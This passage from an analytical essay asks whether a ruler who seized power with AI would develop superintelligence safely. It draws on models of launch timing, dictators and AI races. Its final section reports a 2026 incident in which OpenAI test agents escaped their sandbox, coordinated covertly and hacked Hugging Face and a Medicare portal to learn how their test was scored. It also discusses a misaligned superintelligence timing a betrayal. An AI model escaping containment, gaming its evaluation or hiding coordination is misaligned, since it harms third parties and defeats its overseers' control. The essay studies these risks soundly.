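The starting risk does not appear in this expression, so people who face a higher starting risk should wait longer but accept the same risk at the end. The table applies his formula to starting risks of 50% and 95%.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 69% | none | 31 years |
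| 10% | 19% | 9 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 4 years | 5 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

Long waits make sense mainly when the starting risk is high and research reduces it slowly but steadily. If research is very fast, it soon removes most of the risk and people can launch. Waiting for very slow research often saves too few lives to make up for the deaths in the meantime.

Most of the waits stay fairly short even when Bostrom adds several complications. People who care less about the distant future should usually wait longer, because the extra centuries count for less. People who expect a much better life after the launch should wait less.

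He also expects safety research to go fastest just after a dangerous system exists, when researchers can study it and use it in their work. So he favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing, often for months or a few years. A victor who took this advice would build the stronger system before freezing development, then keep it in a data centre while his staff tested it, which is safe only if the system stays there.

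The tests could change the launch date. In one version of the model, a system's chance of failing each test equals its true risk of causing a catastrophe. A system with an 80% risk fails four tests in five, while systems with 10% and 20% risks both usually pass. The best plan is to launch early after a run of passes and to keep working after failures. Testing helps only if the person in charge is willing to let a failed test delay the launch.

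### The objections

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects to leaving out future generations, and holds Bostrom responsible for publishing this analysis first and postponing the wider one. He also complains that the model mostly counts people's well-being and ignores what they want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Yet in some cases the model favours an immediate launch at a risk of 95%. (In the simplest version, this happens only if waiting hardly reduces the risk at all.)

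Häggström's other main objection is that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent in his paper. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches a superintelligence. Bostrom does say that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and that he has left the interests of future generations for later work.

Carlsmith accepts much of the logic but thinks it justifies longer delays. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people, or 0.75%, die each year. Even if a safe superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths, waiting another year is worthwhile for people now alive if it lowers the risk from AI by roughly one percentage point. For civilisation as a whole, he assumes a 0.1% yearly risk of some other existential catastrophe, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, so a reduction of about 0.1 percentage points a year would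 be enough. He thinks research could easily achieve this for at least a few years, and possibly for much longer.

Carlsmith suspects that Bostrom's 2.5% death rate is too high, though he hasn't fully worked out why their figures differ. The likely reason is that Bostrom gives everyone the same chance of dying each year, whereas real death rates are low for the young and climb steeply with age. People can have 40 years left on average while few of them die in the next ten. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, using a death rate of 0.75% in Bostrom's formula lengthens the wait from nine years to about 20. This probably overcorrects, because today's population would age during those 20 years and die at a higher rate.

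He also doubts that the model describes what people care about. If it did, he says, people should be obsessed with staying alive until a safe superintelligence arrives, and most plainly aren't. But he agrees with Bostrom that delay has downsides. Someone who insisted on a formal proof of safety before launching might wait too long, since other dangers would continue in the meantime.

The moral objections show that Bostrom's model is an incomplete guide to what humanity should do, but they give a selfish dictator much less reason to reject its reasoning. He has already taken power without asking for anyone's consent, and he may care very little about future generations. He may also be more interested than most people in living for a thousand years.

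### How long one ruler might wait

A made-up example, simpler than Bostrom's model, shows how a selfish ruler's age could affect his decision. Suppose that the ruler only wants to live to see a successful superintelligence. He has a yearly chance *m* of dying, and the launch would kill him with probability *r*(*t*) if it took place after *t* years. His chance of getting what he wants is

e<sup>−*mt*</sup>(1 − *r*(*t*)).

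His chance of living to see a good outcome is the chance that he lives until the launch times the chance that the launch goes well. If the risk of a bad launch starts at 50% and falls by about 26% a year (as e<sup>−0.3*t*</sup>), his chance is highest if he launches when the risk has fallen to *m*/(*m* + 0.3), where *m* is his yearly death rate. In recent American life tables, men reach the death rates below at roughly the ages shown, and women reach them several years later.

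| Yearly chance of death | Approximate age | Wait | Risk at launch | Chance of living to see a success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.75% | Mid-fifties | 10 years | 2.4% | 90% |
| 2.5% | About 70 | 6 years | 7.7% | 79% |
| 5% | Late seventies | 4 years | 14% | 70% |

All three rulers would do better to wait than to launch immediately, which gives each of them only a 50% chance. But the oldest accepts nearly six times as much risk as the youngest, and he imposes that risk on everyone else.

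These estimated waits are slightly too long because the ruler's chance of dying rises as he ages. If it rises by about 9% a year, the ruler in his mid-fifties waits about eight years and accepts a risk of nearly 5%.

The speed of safety research makes a bigger difference. If the risk fell by only about 5% a year, the ruler in his late seventies would do best to launch immediately, at a risk of 50%. The one in his mid-fifties would wait about 27 years if his yearly chance of dying stayed at 0.75%. If that chance rose by 9% a year, he would wait only about 11 years and accept a risk of about 28%. So a victor who removed his rivals but neglected safety research might still launch early, because he might not live long enough to see the system made safe.

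Fear of being overthrown shortens the wait, as old age does. Suppose the ruler in his mid-fifties also has a 5% chance each year of dying in a coup, and believes a superintelligence would protect him. He then waits less than four years and accepts a 16% risk. He might be better off using early AI to make himself harder to overthrow before trying anything stronger.

The example leaves out the ruler's heirs. A ruler who cared only about his dynasty's survival, and expected it to last as long as civilisation, could replace his own death rate with Carlsmith's 0.1% yearly risk. He would then wait about 17 years and accept a risk of only 0.3%. Real rulers presumably care about both themselves and their families, so an old ruler who loves his grandchildren might wait longer than a younger one with no children.

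A ruler's ideology could also affect whether he wants to wait. He might consider immortality blasphemous and not want a longer life, or he might want a superintelligence to spread his religion and be willing to die in the attempt. A ruler who lives comfortably may also prefer 15 safe years to a gamble on many centuries. Bostrom makes a similar point about comfortable people, who have more to lose from an early launch than people who are poor, old or ill.

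Early AI might also extend the ruler's life without superintelligence. If it halved the death rate of the 70-year-old in the table, his wait would grow from six years to more than eight. Bostrom suggests that if people were confident that the decline caused by ageing would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to postpone superintelligence for 50 years. But he doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would quickly cut death rates, because new treatments need trials and take time to reach most patients. A ruler could get a treatment before anyone else, but he would still want to know whether it worked.

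That gives a selfish ruler a reason to freeze general AI while allowing narrow medical systems to improve. Carlsmith discusses a similar proposal by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who wants developers to build "tool AI" instead of highly capable, general and autonomous systems. Aguirre hopes such tools could supply much of what people want from stronger AI. Carlsmith expects them to supply less than Aguirre hopes. If Carlsmith is right, the ruler's doctors would eventually ask for more dangerous AI.

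A ruler who intends to launch a stronger AI may never do it. Bostrom suggests in a footnote that a single dominant actor could postpone the launch indefinitely, perhaps because each time the date arrives, the danger is immediate and the benefits seem distant. Regular changes of leadership could have a similar effect, since leaders who take office at 50 and hand over power at 60 may each prefer to leave the gamble to their successor. A dictator who rules until he dies is more likely to reach an age at which the gamble looks attractive.

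### Why a ruler might distrust an able servant

The ruler might also prefer early AI because a more capable system could overthrow him. Economists have studied the same fear in rulers choosing human ministers. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin's *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011) examines why dictators so often appoint mediocre people to important posts.

In one model, a dictator depends on a minister, called the vizier, whom an enemy may invite into a plot. An able vizier can tell whether the plot is likely to succeed, so he joins when the dictator is weak and stays loyal when the dictator is strong. A less able vizier can't tell, and he will probably die if he joins a plot that fails, so he is more likely to stay loyal in both cases. Talleyrand, Napoleon's brilliant former foreign minister, behaved much like the able vizier. He began advising the Russian tsar against Napoleon in 1808,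 and helped restore the French monarchy in 1814, when Napoleon was losing.

The dictator therefore trades some competence for loyalty. Weak dictators give up the most competence, because an able vizier has more chances to betray them successfully. Egorov and Sonin add that dictators can't credibly promise failed plotters anything milder than death, and that this is one reason democracies tend to have more talented people in government.

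One of the two later called this a "toy model" in *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), and said that such models often can't provide precise estimates or forecasts. So the model can't predict how much AI capability a particular victor would tolerate, but it suggests what he would worry about.

*The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov 2016) considers how a subordinate's options elsewhere affect his loyalty. In the paper's model, the subordinate chooses how loyal to be in each period, and his choice affects the dictator's chance of survival. An able official has less to lose if the dictator falls, because he would be useful to the next ruler too. The dictator may therefore feel safer with a minister whom nobody else would hire.

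If the victor suspects that a stronger AI would behave like an able vizier, he has good reason to keep the AI he has. A superintelligence would be far better than Talleyrand at judging when a betrayal would succeed. It also might not need another ruler to hire it, since it could take power for itself.

### When rulers block useful technology

*Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) explains why a ruler might reject an innovation that would make his country much richer and bring him more tax revenue. The innovation could weaken the advantages that keep him in office, for example by enriching people outside his circle or bringing workers together in cities. He might then lose power before he could collect much of the extra revenue.

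In Acemoglu and Robinson's model in "Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective", rulers are unlikely to block new technology when they face strong political competition or are firmly entrenched. The rulers who block it are those in between, who are secure enough to have something to protect but could be brought down by a big change.

Suppose, for example, that a technology would raise the ruler's income by half. He should adopt it if his chance of keeping power with it is more than two-thirds of his chance without it.

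| Ruler's position | Chance of keeping power without it | Chance of keeping power with it | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Many strong competitors | 30% | 25% | Adopt |
| Firmly entrenched | 99% | 97% | Adopt |
| Secure unless things change | 90% | 50% | Block |
| The same ruler, facing a foreign threat | 40% | 50% | Adopt |

The last row shows how a foreign threat can lead a ruler to stop blocking new technology. Keeping technology backward to protect his position at home gains him little if he expects a stronger neighbour to invade. Acemoglu and Robinson illustrate this with the history of industrialisation. The Russian and Austrian governments were slow to allow railways and factories, partly because they feared the political consequences. After Russia lost the Crimean War to industrial powers in 1856, its government became much keener on railways.

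Japan's turn to imported rifles after 1853 fits the same pattern. A victor who controlled only one country might likewise fear stronger AI at home but fear a foreign army equipped with it even more. A victor who ruled the world would face no foreign army, so he would lack this reason to stop waiting.

A superintelligence might be worth far more to a ruler than a 50% rise in income. If he valued it at ten times what he already had, he should be willing to let his chance of keeping power fall from 90% to just above 9%. He probably wouldn't value it that highly if he only wanted more palaces, but he might if he wanted to live for another thousand years.

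### Why security might make a ruler careful

The economist Mancur Olson, in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), argues that even a selfish ruler might have reason to look after his country. He compares two kinds of bandit. A roving bandit takes everything a village has and moves on, so the villagers soon have little reason to produce anything. A stationary bandit stays and takes part of every harvest, so he does better by leaving the villagers enough to keep working and by protecting them from other bandits.

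A ruler who takes half of any extra income will pay up to half the value of a loss to prevent it. If an irrigation system is worth 100 million dollars to the country, he will spend up to 50 million of his own to protect it. For the same reason, he has a large stake in preventing an AI takeover, in which he would lose his position and all his future taxes. He can also pay for several years of safety research out of the income he expects to collect later.

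Olson's argument depends on how long the ruler expects to stay in power. If he expects to lose power next year, he has little reason to leave a factory alone when he could seize it and sell the machines, as a roving bandit would. With AI, he may gamble on a poorly tested superintelligence because he doesn't expect to rule long enough to benefit from a safer one. Olson thought that a clear line of succession could make a ruler plan further ahead, since a king who expects his son to inherit has more reason to preserve the kingdom.

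An old ruler without an heir he cares about has a short time horizon even if nobody is trying to overthrow him. Without better medicine, a man in his late seventies can expect to live only about another ten years. He may have to risk building superintelligence to get the longer life that would give him a reason to be careful.

Olson's stationary bandit also wants his villagers to produce more. If stronger AI would make the country ten times richer, he has a reason to build it as well as a reason to take precautions. If AI did most of the country's work, his income would depend more on data centres and robot factories than on people, so he might guard the machines well but take fewer precautions on his subjects' behalf.

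### When the able servant is an AI

These theories differ on how security affects a ruler's willingness to accept a stronger AI. In Egorov and Sonin's model, a secure dictator can risk appointing a more able vizier, so he is more likely to accept one. Acemoglu and Robinson's entrenched ruler also has little reason to block a stronger AI. Olson's secure ruler has more to protect and more time to protect it, so he should at least insist on extensive testing first.

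An insecure ruler is harder to predict. He could keep his AI weak because he fears betrayal, or gamble on a stronger one because he expects to lose power soon. His decision may depend on who threatens him. He may refuse to give a more powerful tool to officials he distrusts, but build the stronger AI if he fears a foreign army and hopes the AI will save him.

All three theories were developed for human subordinates and subjects, and the link between ability and disloyalty might not hold for an AI. An aligned superintelligence would serve the ruler however capable it became, whereas a minister has ambitions of his own. The ruler would no longer have to choose between competence and loyalty, and might replace all his ministers. A misaligned superintelligence would make that tradeoff much worse, because it would be far better than any person at choosing when to betray him.

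So the ruler's decision would depend heavily on whether he trusted the next generation of AI. If he was certain it would be loyal, he would see himself as the entrenched ruler in the table, with a 97% chance of keeping power after building it. If he thought it might well be misaligned, he could put that chance at 50% and refuse to build it, even if he had no human rivals. Early AI's obedience during the coup could make him more confident that the next generation would be loyal, but it wouldn't be very good evidence of that.

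He also could not rely on the methods that kept human ministers in line. A threat to shut down a superintelligence works only if he can still carry it out, and may encourage a misaligned one to act first. An offer to spare it if it admitted its real aims would be no more credible than the same offer made to one of Egorov and Sonin's disloyal viziers.

If the victor keeps AI weak because he distrusts it, he will need more people to run the army and the police. These are the ambitious subordinates that Egorov and Sonin's dictator feared. After one of his generals tried to overthrow him, the victor might decide that even a superintelligence of doubtful loyalty was safer than human subordinates.

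## What formal models say about safety with and without rivals

An old or insecure ruler may hurry to build stronger AI even when he has no rivals. AI companies also hurry because they can lose market share if they do extra testing, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Economists and philosophers have built several models of the pressure to hurry. These models help separate the reasons for haste that depend on rivals from those that would remain without any, though they can't predict what a particular victor would do.

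### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which is how fast it could work if it took no precautions, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's safety level is the probability that the world avoids disaster. If the winner chose 0.4, the chance of disaster is 60%, regardless of the safety levels the other teams chose.

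In the model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021), winning without a disaster is worth 1, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Losing to a team that avoids disaster is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 0.5, each team thinks a rival's safe victory is half as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, both know this, and *e* is 0.5. If the stronger team chose a safety level of 0.6, its score would be 0.3. The weaker team could beat that score by choosing a safety level just under 0.4, for a payoff of nearly 0.4. If it lost, it would get only half of 0.6, or 0.3, so it would rather win.

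The stronger team therefore has to cut its safety to 0.4, the level at which the weaker team no longer gains by overtaking it. To win, the weaker team would then have to cut its own safety below 0.2, and it would get no more than the 0.2 it can get by losing. The stronger team wins, as it would have if neither team had taken precautions, but there is a 60% risk of a disaster that neither team wants.

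In general, if the gap between the two leading teams is Δ, the winner's safety level is Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. If *e* is 0.5, a gap of 0.5 lets the stronger team be completely safe. If *e* is 1, the gap of 0.2 in the example allows a safety level of only 0.2. If a victor rules only one country and foreign governments think a dictator with superintelligence would be almost as bad as a disaster, they will sacrifice more safety to overtake him, and he will need a larger lead to be equally safe.

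Extra teams also raise the risk, because the top two are then likely to be closer in capability. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and *e* is 1, the average risk of disaster is 67% with two teams, 75% with three and 83% with five. *Racing to the precipice* shows that the danger can also grow when teams know more about one another.

A team with no rivals can't be overtaken, so it chooses a safety level of 1, meaning complete safety, and the risk disappears. This result follows almost directly from the assumptions that any team can achieve complete safety by going slowly enough and that the only downside of delay is losing the lead. If alignment is hard, a victor might be unable to eliminate the risk, however careful it was.

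Bova and colleagues study another way to reduce the risk, which doesn't require removing the rival. Under a "windfall clause", the winner gives part of its profits to causes that the losers value too. Suppose both teams in the example pledge half the prize to causes they like fairly well, so that a donation seems 20% as bad as a disaster. Their effective enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.28, and the risk falls from 60% to 28%. The agreement works only if the loser expects the winner to pay, but Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings.

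### How much of the haste comes from rivals

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to estimate the size of each reason for haste. Gan models three companies during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI is better than human scientists in every field. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Gan takes both figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. In the model, slowing down reduces the risk because it gives safety research more time to accumulate.

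Gan adds up the danger over the whole period as a cumulative hazard *H*, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e<sup>−*H*</sup>. At full speed *H* is about 1.39. If all three companies took a month longer, it would fall by about 0.083, or 8.3%. The companies refuse the extra month for three reasons:

- Discounting makes later profits worth less, at a rate of 0.25% a month.
- A company that slows down makes the others safer too, but counts only the benefit to itself. Gan calls this the hazard externality. It adds 0.50% to the reduction in hazard that the company demands before it will accept a month's delay.
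- A company that slows down is also less likely to win the commercial prize. A one-year lead multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5, and this contest adds another 7.5%.

These add up to about 8.3%, so each company keeps racing and puts half its computing power into capability research. The table shows what happens in Gan's model when some of the reasons disappear.

| Reasons for haste that remain | Hazard reduction needed to accept a month's delay | Share of computing power in capability research | Risk of catastrophe |
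| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Discounting and the contest | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| Discounting and the hazard externality | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| Discounting only | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

If Gan removes the contest first, the risk falls from 75% to 12%, so the contest looks like nearly the whole problem. If he removes the hazard externality first, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest then lowers it to 6%. Each factor multiplies the other's effect, so there is no single correct way to divide the risk between them. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the total fall from 75% to 6%. In a version where full speed carries a 25% risk, the contest accounts for 44%, and the hazard externality matters slightly more.

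Gan's game needs at least two companies, but putting a single company into his formula leaves discounting as the only reason to hurry. A victor who ruled the world would then behave as in the last row, taking 69 months over the takeoff period instead of 18. A victor who had merged his own country's companies but still faced one foreign project would be closer to Gan's two-company case, with a takeoff period of about 28 months and a 53% risk. In this model, going from three competitors to two lowers the risk by 22 percentage points, and going from two to one lowers it by another 47.

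These numbers depend heavily on Gan's choices. Nobody has measured the 7.5%. Gan set the strength of the contest so that companies would put half their computing power into research, so the contest accounts for whatever discounting and the hazard externality don't explain. If safety research taught people nothing, slowing down would only prolong the danger, and neither racing companies nor a sole ruler would slow down. The model also stops counting danger once AI has surpassed the best human experts, because it assumes that AI still under control could help align its successors. For a victor with early AI, much of the danger may come after that point.

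Gan gets the same result as for a sole actor if an enforceable rule makes every company go slowly. He also gets it if every company publishes its findings about capabilities at once, because then nobody can get ahead. Either would avoid concentrating power in one person. But a company that slowed down by itself would achieve only 27% of the reduction that the common rule brings.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that more companies make the race more dangerous. In its model, companies divide a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety, and they put more into speed as the number of companies rises. Above a critical number, companies race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), her policy school, that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it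 took part, so it may as well try to win. A sole actor could avoid that catastrophe by not building the AI.

Bueno de Mesquita's group and Gan differ on whether one company's restraint would spread. In the group's model, according to UChicago Harris, a company that convincingly commits to caution should lead its competitors to slow down too, possibly leaving all of them better off. In Gan's main example, competitors respond to even an extreme slowdown by cutting research only from 50% of their computing power to 35%.

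### When rivals hold one another back

Rivals don't always race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. A safety threshold rises steadily as researchers learn more. Whenever the more advanced company's AI is above the threshold, both companies risk disaster, and the risk grows the further above it the AI is.

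If the risk of disaster is low, the companies race for as long as they survive, because each expects to gain more from getting ahead than it expects to lose in a disaster. If the risk is high, they can't sustain a permanent race, since a disaster would wipe out all their future profits. The leading company does better to pause until safety catches up, even while its rival gains on it. If the risk is intermediate, the companies may either race or advance only as fast as safety does, depending on what each expects the other to do.

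Secrecy makes cooperation harder. If a company can hide its newest system for a year, it can build up a year's lead before its competitor responds. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* therefore defends having rivals only if they can see what the others are doing and the danger is large and obvious to all of them. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by contrast, competitors who gain a great deal by arriving first deploy early however large the shared catastrophe would be. The results may differ because the companies in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can watch each other and change course.

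In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and ask how far competition pushes companies past the point where they would stop if they had no rivals. In their model, stopping is permanent, and only further development is dangerous. A company keeps going until the extra profit from slightly better technology no longer justifies the extra risk.

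In one example, companies split a market according to whose technology is better, and better technology also makes the market more valuable. With the paper's sample numbers, competitors could accept a risk of disaster as high as 78% before they stopped. A company whose only competitor never got started would accept about 44%, because it could still take the rest of that competitor's customers. A company with no competitor at all would accept about 22%. If better technology didn't help a company take customers from its competitor, the accepted risk would be 22% in all three cases.

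The 22% comes from the wealth that better technology brings, so a victor would have the same reason to accept it. But he would avoid another danger described in the same paper. If two competitors learn too slowly that one of them has stopped, both may keep going until disaster is certain. If they trust each other too little, this is the only possible outcome. A sole ruler doesn't have to wait for a rival to stop, unless he suspects that a hidden project is about to overtake him.

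A sole ruler's fear of losing power can replace some of the pressure from rivals. In Gan's formula, a yearly chance of losing power works like a higher discount rate, if the ruler expects to be safe once he has the stronger AI. At a 6% yearly chance, he would accept a 12% risk of catastrophe, and at 26% he would accept a 33% risk. To go as fast as the three racing companies, he would have to believe the chance was about 60% a year.

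### When competition makes AI safer

Customers can also punish a careless company by going to its competitors. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies a market in which one developer supplies a language model to several competing businesses. His example is travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which would damage the agency's reputation or bring a penalty. The developer and the agencies can both pay for safety training that makes such accidents rarer.

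Tsoy finds that competition generally makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profits. Having fewer accidents lowers an agency's costs, so it can sell more holidays, partly by taking sales from the others. Suppose two agencies sell similar holidays and each earn $100,000 a year. One could use safety training to cut its costs, including the cost of accidents, by a fifth. With plausible numbers in Tsoy's equations, its profit rises to about $178,000 and its competitor's falls to about $75,000. The agency would therefore pay up to $78,000 a year for the training. Someone who owned both agencies would pay only up to $53,000, because the other $25,000 of the gain is profit lost by the second agency.

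The wish to take business from a competitor can increase spending on safety, just as it increases speed in Gan's model. Competition rewards safety if customers can tell which product is safer and care about it, but it rewards speed if they mostly want the most capable model.

The result is weakest for the developer of the underlying model, the company that matters most here. Tsoy finds that this developer may spend too little on safety because it doesn't receive the full benefit of preventing accidents. He also considers only fairly small errors and leaves out catastrophes. This omission matters because a travel agency can replace a chatbot that makes a mistake, but an AI takeover might leave no one able to switch suppliers.

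Most of this mechanism would disappear if one person seized control of every AI company. Dissatisfied customers would have nowhere else to go, and the ruler could keep accidents out of the news. Any fine he imposed on his own companies would come back to him. Some failures would still cost him money directly, for example if a faulty system ruined a harvest he had planned to tax. He could also keep several companies, make them compete for his contracts and punish the ones with bad safety records. That would preserve some of the benefit, as long as the companies' managers feared the fines more than bringing him bad news.

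Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that the advantage of going first can lead companies to deploy AI too early, but that some may wait to learn from a competitor's experience. Either choice can reduce the companies' combined profits. Having one company go first while others watch has some value for safety. A victor with no competitors would have to run all the experiments alone, and if only one AI system were in use, a fault might appear everywhere at once.

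### What the winner knows and stands to lose

Carlsmith's two-country example shows why losing a rival might make someone more careful. If a country rushes, the risk of human extinction is 50%, compared with 10% if neither country rushes. But if it waits and its rival rushes, perhaps with less care, the risk is 60%.

A country that only wanted to avoid extinction would wait if it expected its rival to wait. If it were sure that the rival would rush, it would do better to rush first, which would lower the risk from 60% to 50%. It would also do better to rush if it thought the chance of the rival rushing was above 80%, because at 80% the average risk from waiting is also 50%. Two governments that wanted to wait could both rush because neither trusted the other.

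Without the rival, the choice is between 50% and 10%. A sole actor who believed those figures would need an extraordinary reason to rush. This is the best short argument that seizing power could make AI safer. It requires only that the victor want to live and understand the risk, even if he isn't kind.

The ruler may not understand the risk. If he believes that rushing carries a 12% risk, waiting seems to lower it by only two points, and an ageing ruler might well accept that difference for a few extra years of stronger AI, though everyone would still face the 50% risk. He wouldn't have to be unusually foolish to make this mistake, because his early AI obeyed him during the coup and his officials may tell him what he wants to hear.

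Gan's model illustrates how much it could matter if a sole ruler misjudged the risk. Suppose the risk of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, but he thinks it is 5%. He would choose a speed suited to a 5% risk, and the actual chance of catastrophe would be about 65%. If he thought the risk at full speed was 10%, the actual chance would be a little under 40%. According to Gan, surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5% to 10%. So in a world as dangerous as Gan's main example, a ruler who accepted the typical expert's estimate could lose most of the safety he had gained by removing his rivals.

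Having several developers does not protect against this kind of mistake, and may make it worse. If five developers each have an independent 20% chance of badly underestimating the danger, there is a 67% chance that at least one does, and that one may go ahead while the others hesitate. A sole ruler makes only one estimate, but people who gamble on a coup are probably more optimistic about risks than most, so such a ruler's chance of being badly wrong may be well above 20%.

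A ruler might also understand the danger and not care. Suppose a disaster would kill most of his subjects, but he thinks his bunkers and doctors give him a 90% chance of surviving it. A 50% risk of disaster then gives him only a 5% risk of dying, and waiting would reduce that by only four percentage points. In Gan's formula, expecting to survive has the same effect as underestimating the danger. A ruler who knew that full speed carried a 75% risk, but expected to escape 96% of catastrophes unharmed, would go about as fast as the one who thought the risk was 5%.

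Companies already have a version of this problem because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, many of the harms from AI fall on other people. Even a ruler who guards carefully against AI takeover to protect his own position has less selfish reason to prevent an AI-designed plague or the collapse of a distant province's food supply.

Most of these models assume that the winner knows the risk and will suffer if there is a disaster. In *Racing to the precipice*, a team knowingly chooses its level of risk, and a disaster leaves it with nothing. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, companies know how the danger grows with their technology, and a disaster permanently ends their profits. The models don't require companies to care about anyone else, though Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies did.

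People who expect a victor to be careful usually think he will meet both conditions, at least for AI takeover. People who expect him to be careless usually doubt that he will know the risk. The models can't settle that disagreement because they assume everyone judges the danger correctly. They also leave out anyone who might correct a ruler's mistake. A rival or a journalist who showed him that the risk was 50%, when he had thought it was 12%, might do more for safety than several years without competition.

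## Who has caught safety failures in practice, and what happens when no outsider can

Somebody has to notice a problem before anyone can correct a ruler's estimate of the risk. In 2026, AI agents broke out of their tests at several companies, and the published timelines show who noticed and what made the companies respond.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent system had broken into its servers. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's own monitoring detected the intrusion, with help from a language model that sorts through security alerts. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement but didn't know whose model was responsible.

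The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent has to find and exploit a flaw in a program. OpenAI intended the agents to have no internet access and no contact with one another. They bypassed both restrictions and attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, mainly to try to learn how the test was scored.

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert about odd activity in OpenAI's own network led investigators to files that the agents had stored with another online service. The files included Hugging Face credentials, and on 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation. OpenAI disclosed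 the incident publicly on 21 July.

OpenAI might well have discovered the break-in without Hugging Face's announcement, since its own alert led it to the stolen credentials. But it had missed earlier chances to prevent the break-in. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board. About a month later, on 27 June, a monitoring tool picked up suspicious activity, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. In early July the agents' activity crashed the system that hosted the message board. OpenAI rebuilt it and restarted the tests four days before the attack on Hugging Face began. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders who dealt with the crash hadn't understood that agents were using the system to communicate.

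Hugging Face could investigate the attack partly because it had a choice of AI suppliers. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an attacker from a victim studying an attack. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. If one ruler controlled every capable model, a victim might have no alternative.

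Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, later spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and they took no payment. But OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although they say that, apart from the removals they noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also had no mandate to examine OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes. So the public has an independent account of what the agents did but must rely mostly on OpenAI to explain why its staff failed to stop them.

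In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, one commenter called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have the access that America's National Transportation Safety Board gets after a plane crash, by law if companies won't offer it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR also wants broader investigations, in which outsiders would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's fixes would work. This could take weeks or months. Some outsiders can already compel answers. In August the Alabama attorney general's office sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other states asked the company to preserve its documents.

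### Failures that developers found themselves

After the break-in, OpenAI searched the records of billions of test and training runs for similar incidents. One it found involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an agent researching medical spending had hacked a Medicare statistics portal in the early hours of 19 June and retrieved data that wasn't public. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

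OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August but did not tell the agency that runs Medicare until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. It emailed a public address for security tips at 2.42 am, Australian time, and nobody at the agency noticed the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. By then the company had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Some may have noticed something themselves, but the Medicare case suggests that victims can fail to detect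 even an attack that Kwon called "not super-sophisticated".

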